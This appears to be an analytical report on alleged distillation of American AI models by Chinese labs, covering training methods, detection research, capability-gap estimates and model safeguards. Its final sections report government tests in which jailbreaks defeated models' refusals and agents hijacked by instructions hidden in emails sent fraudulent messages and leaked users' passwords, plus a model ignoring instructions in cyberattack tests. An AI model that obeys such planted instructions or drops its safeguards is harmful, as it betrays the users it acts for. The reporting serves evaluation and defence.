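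R1-Zero does not fully prove that a model can learn to reason without a teacher, because its pretraining data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024. OpenAI's o1, the first of the new reasoning models, appeared a month later, so Qwen2-Math-7B could not have been trained on traces from any of them. After reinforcement learning, it scored a modest 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the standard version of the model.

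In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a set of reasoning traces useful. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, changing one step of the process at a time. For each experiment, they fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples. They then combined the best choices to build a set of 1.2 million examples, with 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science.

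Fine-tuning on this set, with no reinforcement learning, raised the model's score on AIME 2025 from 8 to 53 percent and its score on recent programming problems from 16 to 52 percent. The team had kept both tests out of the experiments until the end, so it had not tuned the data to them. The model's score on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which need specialist knowledge as well as reasoning, fell from 13 to 10 percent. The model seems to have learned from the traces how to work through problems, but to have gained little expert knowledge.

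The choice of questions mattered a great deal. With R1 writing all the answers, changing only the source of the coding questions moved the average score from 21.6 to 38.8. Removing answers that looked wrong did not help, so a model can apparently still learn a useful method from an imperfect trace. The team got good results by asking the teacher model each question sixteen times, so it needed fewer questions to build a large dataset.

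The best teacher in mathematics, code and science was QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model that is much smaller than R1 and scores lower on average. In the comparison using mathematics questions, models trained on QwQ's answers averaged 44.2 across all the tests, while those trained on R1's averaged 41.6. Guha and colleagues tried only three teachers and one small student model, so a frontier lab might get a different ranking. But a developer can't assume that answers from the strongest American model will help most.

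### The teacher as examiner

A lab can also have the teacher grade a student's attempts during reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek allegedly did with Claude. This works for essays and advice, where no simple program can check whether an answer is good, but it takes many exchanges with the teacher.

In each step of R1-Zero's training, the model wrote sixteen answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. DeepSeek marked all of the answers, about 5.3 million, with automatic checks. If Claude had graded each one in a separate exchange, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have run out after 293 steps, less than 3 percent of the run.

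Lambert's August 2026 survey, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, rejects the idea that Chinese labs use the strongest American models as teachers throughout reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks doing so would cost too much and help little, because model graders are unreliable. Interconnects had also noted in February that DeepSeek's requests were spread over so many accounts that a live training run was very unlikely to depend on them.

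A method that uses the teacher less is to collect a sample of its grades and train a separate model to predict them. DeepSeek did this for R1, with its own V3 as the judge. V3 compared each pair of answers to the same request four times, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, which took at least 264,000 comparisons. The trained grader could then mark any number of answers without further use of the teacher. But students learn to exploit such graders, so DeepSeek used this kind of score only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage.

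The teacher can also write the problems. For a coding task, it might produce a broken program and a test that passes only when the program is fixed. The student tries the task many times and learns from its successful attempts. In February Anthropic wrote that labs sought "tens of thousands of unique tasks" for this kind of reinforcement learning. In September it said that Zhipu had Claude write tasks, supply solutions and build the tests.

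Exchanges support much more training when a lab uses them to create tasks. The published settings for R1-Zero imply about 208,000 different questions, and the model tried each one sixteen times whenever it came up. One exchange that produces a good task can therefore support sixteen or more attempts, while one used for grading may mark only one. Tens of thousands of usable tasks would contribute substantially to a run of that size. An audit that searched the training data for Claude's answers could miss this help altogether, because the student model trains on its own answers.

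### From exchanges to tokens

The fine-tuning set for R1 held 804,745 examples, averaging 5,355 tokens each. By Anthropic's count in February, DeepSeek had 150,000 exchanges with Claude, less than a fifth of the number of examples in that set, and MiniMax had 13 million, about sixteen times the number of examples.

Anthropic did not publish the length of the exchanges, so the totals in the table are estimates based on one training example per exchange, each as long as R1's average. The table compares these totals with the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model.

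| | Exchanges or examples | Tokens | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude | 150,000 | 0.8 billion | 0.005% |
| R1's fine-tuning set | 804,745 | 4.3 billion | 0.03% |
| MiniMax's exchanges with Claude | 13 million | 70 billion | 0.5% |

Interconnects assumes longer exchanges, of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. That would give DeepSeek 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens and MiniMax 130 to 325 billion, at most 2.2 percent of the pretraining total. For comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, had 20 billion tokens. Lambert considers a set ten times that size reasonable and thinks the MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges together could meaningfully improve a model.

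On these figures, neither lab collected nearly enough text from Claude in those campaigns to replace pretraining. MiniMax had enough for a very large fine-tuning set. DeepSeek had too little for one the size of R1's, but it had several times the 31,600 examples that Guha and colleagues used in each experiment. That is enough to test an idea or teach a narrow skill, particularly to a small model.

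The comparison can't show how much either lab's models improved. R1's fine-tuning set was only 0.03 percent as large as its pretraining data, yet fine-tuning a smaller Qwen model on the same examples improved its reasoning far more than reinforcement learning had. The effect depends on whether the model already has the skill being taught, so a small share of the tokens can have a large effect and billions more may add little.

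One example per exchange is also a high estimate, since some exchanges may have been used only to grade other answers. Coding software also often resends the whole conversation with each request, so a long session can contain the same text dozens of times. But an exchange that produced a good task could be more useful than its length suggests.

### Starting point or main source of progress

Training on a teacher's answers usually comes before most of the reinforcement learning, so its value depends on how much reinforcement learning could have achieved without it. In June 2026 Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, argued that people had exaggerated the effect of distilling frontier models. Millidge thinks that distilled data is mostly "cold-start" material, used to get a model started on reasoning, and that the large gains come when the model practises on problems with checkable answers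 and learns from its own attempts.

The mathematics of R1's training shows why a first grasp matters. The algorithm gives each of the sixteen answers to a question an advantage, which tells training whether to make that answer more or less likely:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the sixteen rewards) ÷ their standard deviation

Here *rᵢ* is the reward for answer *i*. If all sixteen answers are wrong and get the same reward, none is better than the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model has a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem on each try, its chance of at least one success in sixteen tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6 percent, so almost all the computing used on such problems is wasted. If a few thousand examples from a teacher raise the chance per try to 5 percent, the chance of at least one success in sixteen rises to 56 percent.

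A small amount of copied material can help a model a lot if it almost never succeeds, but much less if it already succeeds fairly often. R1-Zero's base model could solve 15.6 percent of AIME problems before reinforcement learning began, and it improved without copied traces. Millidge cites that experiment as proof that cold-start data is useful but not essential. A lab without such data can have its model try each problem many times, keep the correct answers and train on those, although this takes more computing.

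Millidge thinks the harder problems in reinforcement learning are building varied tasks, checking answers reliably and stopping the model from cheating, and that labs must develop these abilities themselves. The last claim is less convincing, because if varied tasks are scarce, a teacher model that writes them helps with the stage Millidge considers most important.

Lambert agrees with much of this. According to the August survey, labs use distillation mainly in supervised fine-tuning and in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Lambert says fine-tuning sets now have on the order of a million prompts, and finding good prompts is often harder than getting the answers. A lab still has to generate and filter more data, then do a long course of reinforcement learning. Lambert believes fine-tuning on a teacher's answers now contributes less to a model's final performance than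 it used to, because labs have greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

The exception is a subject in which the student is still weak. Lambert's example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American labs are far ahead. Some questions and answers from a frontier model could help another lab start improving there. This fits the calculation above, in which the benefit is greatest where the student's own attempts nearly always fail.

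Lambert's view comes from his experience training open models, but the survey has no new measurement of the uplift. Millidge doesn't measure it either. Both have a professional interest in the method, since Lambert has used other models' output to train Olmo, and Millidge says Zyphra also prefers distilling models to paying people for data.

Anthropic considers distillation more important. In September the company wrote that in its own research distillation brought "significant uplift" in reasoning, coding and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had collected. It added that better reasoning can improve a model on subjects that the copied answers barely cover. Anthropic can run such experiments more easily than outsiders because it has both Claude and the records of what the labs asked.

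But the published statement gives no figures. The campaigns in the September report ranged from 400,000 exchanges to 151 million, so it is unclear how many "fewer" means. Anthropic also does not say how large the student was, what it could do beforehand or whether it went through reinforcement learning afterwards. The experiments on R1 and OpenThoughts make the claim believable for a small student that has had little training in reasoning, but they don't show that a large model would keep the same advantage at the end of its training.

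Anthropic's finding could therefore be right even if Millidge and Lambert are too. A student model may improve greatly when it first trains on Claude's answers, while a second student trained without them catches up during reinforcement learning. To test this, a lab would have to train the same large model twice, once with Claude's answers and once with answers from another source, and compare the two when all training is finished. Neither Anthropic nor its critics have reported such a test.

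The other possible source is people. American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to find experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning, which Millidge calls distilling from humans. A lab that could not copy a model could buy the same kind of material, but more slowly and at a much higher price. With either source, the student model would still have to generate its own attempts during reinforcement learning. Interconnects points out that these attempts take up most of the computing at that stage and that another model's answers cannot replace them.

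## How far Chinese labs' progress depends on American models

Nobody has published an experiment showing how Claude's answers affected a large Chinese model, so the evidence on how much Chinese labs owe to American ones is indirect. A US official familiar with the talks in Chengdu told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, AsiaOne reports. They said that Chinese labs had also caught up through better model design, data, algorithms and engineering. Reuters did not name any of the three sources or give figures for either view.

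### Reasons to think the labs depend on copying

The argument that Chinese labs depend on American models starts from their shortage of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet Chinese models stay within months of American ones, so something must be making up for the missing chips, and copying could do that. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in February that getting access to "banned" models is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips and setting them up.

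Chinese labs also lack good training data. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of the leading labs in 2026 and found no Chinese industry to match American data companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. Xu calls distillation a shortcut for labs desperate for data. The American agencies go further and claim that distillation is the "core" of the labs' strategy.

MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which fits this account because it suggests the company wanted the newest teacher and had a system ready to use it. But switching takes little effort, since a programmer only has to change the model's name in each request. The speed of the switch is not a measure of how much worse MiniMax's own model would have been with an older Claude or no American model at all.

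In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the model "somewhat distilled" and thought its later training was closer to the American frontier than its pretraining was. One would expect this pattern if the lab relied on copied answers, which help mostly after pretraining. But a lab with too few chips to train and serve a larger model might show the same pattern without copying.

### Models that answer like American ones

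If Chinese models learned from American ones, they might also have picked up the American models' wording, or even their names. In an early test of this, *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), researchers in China used software to write and refine prompts to make a model contradict the facts about who built it. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max each claimed to be another company's model in about a quarter of the attempts, and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus was also among the worst. Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude. Claude and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost no suspicious answers. The results roughly match the later accusations, since neither Anthropic nor the American agencies have named ByteDance in their lists.

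Lee and colleagues also had an AI judge rate how closely each model's answers resembled those of GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 to 5. An older version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 4.10, while Claude scored 3.74 and Meta's Llama 3.63. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 4.05, the same as GLM-4-Plus. Microsoft had openly used GPT-4o to generate much of Phi-4's training data, so the test seems to detect distillation.

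But a model can also pick up ChatGPT's wording from chatbot answers on ordinary web pages, as DeepSeek said its base model may have done. When someone asks such a model who it is, its most likely answer may be that it is ChatGPT. If just one in 10,000 of DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens came from a chatbot, that would be about 1.5 billion tokens, nearly twice the estimate given earlier for all the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

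Lee and colleagues' results support this explanation. They also tested models that had been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model misidentified itself in 29 percent of attempts, compared with 21 percent for Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model. In the finished versions, the rates fell to 8 percent for Llama and zero for Qwen. The test therefore partly measures how thoroughly a developer taught a model its own name, and a developer could easily do this to hide copying.

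A later method deals with some of this by comparing a model with its own ancestor. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, calculated a score for each possible teacher:

score = ℓ_ancestor − ℓ_suspect

Here ℓ is a model's average surprise per token on the teacher's answers, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token. The score is high if the teacher's text is much more predictable to the suspect model than to its ancestor, and the teacher with the highest score is the most likely source. For each of seven models openly trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, the method picked R1 out of ten candidates.

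When Rawat and colleagues applied the method to R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. R1 also assigned much higher probability to o1's unusual Unicode characters than to plain substitutes for them. These results are the best public evidence that R1 learned from o1, which DeepSeek denied to the referees at *Nature*, but they are still weak. The ancestor model used for comparison was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a small model from early 2024, so the difference could come from an extra year of web pages in R1's training data. OpenAI also hides o1's reasoning, and the method's accuracy fell to zero when the researchers tested it on R1's final answers without the reasoning.

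The method also ranked DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview highest as possible teachers of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Rawat and colleagues had no suitable ancestor for gpt-oss and consider that result highly uncertain. They call all their findings about models with unknown teachers preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect distillation without the ancestor model. The method replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five, which gives a profile of a model's grammatical habits. The paper tests it on twelve public models that various groups made by further training two small models distilled from R1. R1's habits were still recognisable in all twelve, although ten had since gone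 through reinforcement learning or similar training with no new text from R1.

Outsiders could use this method on any Chinese model they can query, and later training would not necessarily hide the evidence. But a positive result for Kimi K3 would show only that it had learned from text like Claude's, not how much that text had helped. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, training on only 32 examples was enough to identify the teacher, and so few examples would hardly change what a large model can do.

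### What Chinese labs have invented

One argument against dependence is that Chinese labs have developed methods they could not simply have copied from American models. Epoch cites two of DeepSeek's methods as signs of good research.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in May 2024, reduces the memory a language model needs while it writes. Each layer of a model stores numbers about every earlier token, which it uses to produce the next one. A layer with 128 attention heads that each store two lists of 128 numbers needs 32,768 numbers per token. DeepSeek's method needs 576, or 57 times fewer. Of these, 512 form a compressed list from which the layer can reconstruct what each head needs, and the other 64 record position. Many other models already saved memory by having heads share their lists in eight groups, which takes 2,048 numbers per token. Compared with those models,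 DeepSeek's method reduces storage less than fourfold. Moonshot adopted the method for Kimi K2, as did the French company Mistral for Mistral Large 3.

Group relative policy optimisation, the algorithm behind R1, reduces the computing power needed for reinforcement learning. The previous standard method trained a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an answer would do. DeepSeek removed the second model and instead scored each of sixteen answers to a question against their average. Mistral used a modified version of the algorithm for its reasoning model Magistral, and Lambert's colleagues used one for Olmo 3.

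American companies have adopted Chinese training methods too. Nvidia trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 using multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the method Xiaomi had used to combine several specialist models into one. Xiaomi had built on earlier Western research into training student models on their own answers.

These inventions show that Chinese labs do original research, but they don't rule out copying and may not explain the narrowing gap. Epoch points out that a published method helps a lab catch up only if it helps that lab more than it helps richer rivals, and rivals such as Google can also read DeepSeek's papers. It also notes that many of the biggest advances, including the transformer design behind modern language models and the first reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

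Chinese labs can also follow American research without using American models' answers, so no limit on distillation would end their dependence on that research. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, and part of what they learned from o1 was that such a model could be built. The writer Grace Shao reports in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs* that Lambert told her Chinese labs are good at this kind of fast following. The labs also test one another's inventions, and some told Lambert that a particular one had not improved their own model.

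### How much copying helps

In February Lambert assessed the three labs that Anthropic had just accused. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a "negligible" effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team that much of the company knew nothing about, but that the exchanges attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot were numerous enough to matter. Lambert still would not call distillation "a crucial factor" in what Chinese labs achieve after pretraining, partly because a teacher model's answers sometimes make the student model worse, and labs must experiment to find out which ones help.

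The judgement about DeepSeek may no longer hold. In September Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges over two weeks of July to DeepSeek, about eighty times the February total. Lambert's general point depends less on the totals, because a lab still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

Xu expects that losing access to American models would hurt Chinese labs, but only temporarily. They could buy or produce the missing data, since building a data industry takes far less technology than making advanced chips. Independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax would suffer most. Labs inside large companies can use data from the rest of the business, such as ByteDance's videos or the usage data from Xiaomi's devices.

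Xu wrote before Anthropic's accusations against Alibaba and Xiaomi became public, and took the absence of large companies from the February list as support for this argument. Anthropic has since attributed more exchanges to Alibaba than to any other lab. Alibaba may want Claude's answers without needing them, but its large business evidently did not stop its lab from copying.

Chinese labs may already have a substitute for distillation. Shao says a researcher in Beijing told him that they buy American training data second-hand. An American lab pays for a few months' exclusive use of a dataset, and when that ends, a Chinese lab buys the same data for a tenth or a twentieth of the price. Shao suggests that this delay helps explain why Chinese models trail by several months. This is one person's account, but a steady lag could arise this way without distillation.

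Xu also argues that some copying could help the United States, because a student model can never be more capable than its teacher. Lambert disagrees, saying that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one time ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus's abilities into it so well. A student can overtake its teacher if its developer improves it in other ways.

The most careful estimate comes from Epoch, which guesses that copying lets a lab reach similar abilities with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. The evidence is uneven. Distilling R1 into Qwen models cut the pretraining needed several-fold on a test of graduate-level science and by far more on a mathematics test. Olmo 3, which used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch treats that sixfold saving as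 an upper limit on what distillation saved in that case.

Both sides can cite this estimate. If an American lab has ten times as much computing power as a Chinese lab, and copying makes the Chinese lab's computing four times as effective, the American advantage shrinks to 2.5 times. Copying would then help the Chinese lab more than anything else, but the lab would still be well short of the frontier. Epoch adds that distilled models may do better on popular tests than in general use, and that American labs could protect their best models from copying by selling access only to selected customers.

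### The gap since 2023

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score. The seven-month average lag that Mahmood cited comes from this index, but Epoch AI says the gap has varied between four and fourteen months since 2023. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the think tank SCSP, gives the approximate gap in points, read from Epoch's chart. The table lists these figures with government evaluations and the latest comparison.

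| When | Comparison | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Epoch index | About 26 points |
| January 2025 | Epoch index, after DeepSeek's R1 | About 3 points |
| November 2025 | Epoch index | About 9 points |
| April 2026 | US government tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Mid-2026 | UK government cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | Epoch index, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | 5 points |
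| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis' long-run index, Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 31 points, or 93 days |

The American tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In November 2025 CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones. Five months later DeepSeek V4 Pro was rated the most capable Chinese model and was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

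According to CAISI's text in *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*, it used nine tests, at least two of which had questions that developers could not have seen. A contributor to a forum discussion, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, noticed that two of the widest gaps were on tests that CAISI keeps private. This may be because DeepSeek tuned its model to public tests. The contributor also offered a less charitable reading, that the US government finds American models best on tests only it can run. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls, so an independent repeat of those tests would be useful.

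Kimi K3 briefly made the gap look much smaller. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported in July that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the model had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap. The article's headline put the gap at a couple of weeks.

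Release dates help explain such short estimates. scaling01 noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 came out 7 days after GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Claude Fable 5. But K3 scored lower than both on the main Artificial Analysis ranking, so those intervals understate how far behind it was. Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, with a best guess of six.

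Percentage estimates of the gap are even harder to compare. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). The two organisations used different tests, which probably explains why the May figure is more than three times the April one.

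Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points would equal about seven months. But since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points and only four months, according to Epoch AI. The best scores have evidently been rising faster than their long-run average, so a lab four months behind now has a larger gap in scores to close than it would have had in 2025.

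### Why the gap fits both explanations

The gap in the table narrowed most between September 2023 and January 2025, from about 26 points to 3. The American agencies say only that the copying goes back to at least late 2024, when most of this narrowing had probably already happened. The gap then tripled during 2025, while copying allegedly continued. This weakens the case of the official who called distillation the main reason, but doesn't disprove it, because labs may have copied American models earlier without being noticed. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University team had already trained a Qwen model on o1's answers by November 2024.

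Timing alone cannot decide the matter, and SCSP itself, although it wants stronger action against distillation, accepts that test scores cannot separate copying from Chinese engineering. A simple model shows why. Suppose the American frontier rises by 14 points a year and Chinese labs gain *p* points a year from their own work. They also catch up faster the further behind they are, because there is more to learn. Each year they gain *c* times the gap by copying American models' answers, and *d* times the gap from everything else, such as published papers, new staff and second-hand data. The gap *G* stays the same when both sides advance equally:

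14 = *p* + (*c* + *d*)*G*, so *G* = (14 − *p*) ÷ (*c* + *d*)

Suppose *p* is 7, and *c* and *d* add up to 1. The gap then settles at 7 points, or six months, whether copying supplies four-fifths of the catching up (*c* = 0.8) or one-fifth (*c* = 0.2), because how the sum is split between *c* and *d* doesn't affect the gap. These numbers are invented, but the size of the real gap doesn't show how much copying contributes either. Nor would a narrowing gap, since an increase in *p*, *c* or *d* would narrow it in the same way.

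### American products built on Chinese models

American companies also borrow from Chinese labs. Cursor and Thinking Machines do, and so does Writer, a San Francisco company that sells AI to businesses. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) reports that Writer names Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as the base of its Palmyra x6 model. Writer has not named a base for the previous version, Palmyra X5, which it markets as its own.

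Parikh asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound". Forty answers were enough to identify the right model 92.5 percent of the time. Palmyra X5 and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 were each other's closest match, but Parikh cautions that this does not prove that one came from the other. The same limit applies when similar tests are used to accuse Chinese labs of copying.

Academic researchers also train models on other models' output. s1.1-32B, one of the seven models Rawat and colleagues used to check their method, was trained on R1's answers. In Guha and colleagues' experiments on reasoning traces, the student and the best teacher were both Qwen models.

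Moonshot gains from Cursor's choice of its Kimi model even if nobody pays it. Lambert told Shao that the choice was the strongest sign of credibility Moonshot could get, since Chinese labs struggle to sign contracts with large American businesses.

American and Chinese companies borrow from each other, but not equally. Writer and Cursor used Chinese model weights to build products more cheaply, while the accused Chinese labs allegedly used answers from American models to approach the frontier. Nobody has shown that the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google depend on Chinese ones. If the US government blocked access to Chinese weights, some American start-ups would have to rebuild their products, but the American lead at the frontier would probably change little.

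### Observations that could settle the question

The most direct test is what happens when Chinese labs lose access to American models. If all copying stopped in the model above when the gap was 7 points, then a year later the lab that relied on copying for four-fifths of its catching up would be about 12 points behind, and the lab that relied on it for one-fifth would be about 8 points behind. After six months the gaps would be 9.7 and 7.6 points, probably too close to tell apart, since Epoch's margin of error for DeepSeek-V3.2 alone spans 6 points, from 141 to 147.

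Events in late 2026 look like the start of such a test, but a poor one. Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models harder to copy, and the gap on Artificial Analysis' index has widened since late October. But The Information reports that Chinese developers turned to Gemini instead. The US government also announced tighter chip limits in November. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warns that the gap could reach nine months and blames a combination of export controls, chip development and a crackdown on distillation. If the gap does grow, it will be hard to tell how much each of the three contributed.

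Comparing Chinese labs with one another would be a better test than comparing China with the United States. If Xu is right, Moonshot and MiniMax should fall further behind ByteDance after losing access to American models, since ByteDance has plenty of its own data. Differences in chips would still complicate the comparison. Lambert says ByteDance and Alibaba can use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

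Another approach is to look at tasks where copying was difficult, such as writing cyberattacks. American companies block many requests for these, so a lab that relied on their models should be especially weak at them. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap.

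The British institute's other figures make this less convincing. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind across all subjects, so the lag in cyber skills is no longer than the overall lag. If copying accounted for most of Chinese labs' progress in other subjects, the lag in cyber skills should be clearly longer. The two institutes used different tests, so a fair comparison would need one of them to measure both lags the same way.

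Chinese labs could support the case that they do more than copy by outperforming the American models they can access. Moonshot's models have already led American ones in building web pages and on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so the company must have added something of its own, even if it started from Claude's answers. Matching an ability that American labs had kept to private models would be stronger evidence, because the Chinese lab would have had no answers to copy. To verify this, American labs would have to record when their private models first reached each level of ability, and an outside body would have to hold those records until a Chinese model reached the same level.

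## Safeguards, censorship and state use in Chinese models

American officials object to copying partly because of the models it produces. Kratsios and OpenAI argue that a copied model can have the abilities of an American one without its safeguards, and that authoritarian governments can then use it. But a Chinese model could be dangerous for reasons unrelated to copying, since anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and an authoritarian state can misuse any capable model, including an American one. Stopping distillation would reduce only the danger that comes from copying.

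### DeepSeek's safeguards in 2025

In September 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that also measures the capability gap, published tests of three DeepSeek models: R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4.

R1-0528 was the most secure of the three, but it still answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, programs in which a model reads email or files and acts for a user. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, and agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails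 and gave away users' passwords.

CAISI did not test the models under quite the same conditions. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, so the tests left out any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service. GPT-5 and Opus 4 have no public weights, so their results may reflect their makers' filters as well as their training.

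Open weights alone probably do not explain the difference, because gpt-oss is open-weight too. If the 8 percent weights all four American models equally, gpt-oss answered at most 32 percent of the requests, even if the other three refused them all. A developer can apparently release a model's weights and still train it to resist common jailbreaks much better than R1-0528 did.

The Commerce Department had a stake in the result, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the tests showed "American AI dominates". But Chinese testers have also found weaknesses. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* translates a report by a Chinese state research institute, which tested fifteen DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models in July 2025. The institute rated nine of them medium risk and only four lower.

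### Safeguards in newer models

CAISI's later results are more mixed. The most detailed are in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from July.

| Test | What CAISI did | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | Asked 30 questions with a stated harmful purpose, with and without a public jailbreak | Refused most of them either way |
| Cyber work in many steps | Set ten tasks with no openly malicious framing | Never refused |
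| Sensitive biology questions | Measured how often the model answered, and in how much detail | Answered more often than American models, less often than other Chinese ones |
| Hijacking of agents | Tried 31 public attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents | No attack succeeded |

CAISI also used software to design attacks specifically for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attacks than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American models.

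In the safeguard tests, CAISI left the American companies' filters on and ran the Chinese models without any, as a business hosting them itself might do. The results are useful to a business choosing between the two, but they don't isolate the effect of training. They are also weak evidence about copying, because Anthropic accuses the makers of all three Chinese models in the comparison (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6) of distilling Claude. A Chinese model known to have been trained without American models' answers would have made a better comparison.

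Kimi K3 seems to have weak safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they did not stop the model from attempting any of the offensive work that the testers set. The assessment doesn't compare safeguards with those of American models, because the institutes turned off the American models' filters to measure their full ability. CAISI's separate report on DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) covers only capability and cost. The evidence on V4's safeguards comes from the GLM-5.2 assessment, in which DeepSeek V4 answered sensitive biology questions more often than GLM-5.2 and seemed easier to hijack or jailbreak.

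Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Critics told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that such protections are harder to enforce once others can download and alter the model. In October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 simulated cyberattacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model. The model also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

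CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse a model, because a user with the weights can remove its tendency to refuse. For an attacker who does this, it makes little difference how well Zhipu or DeepSeek trained the model to refuse, or whose answers it learned from, and the same is true of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### Do safeguards pass to a distilled model?

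In its September report, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards that prevent misuse of Claude "do not transfer" when an unauthorised lab distils the model. This is plainly true of some safeguards, such as the filters Anthropic runs on its own computers and its bans on accounts that break its rules. A model cannot learn either of these by training on Claude's answers.

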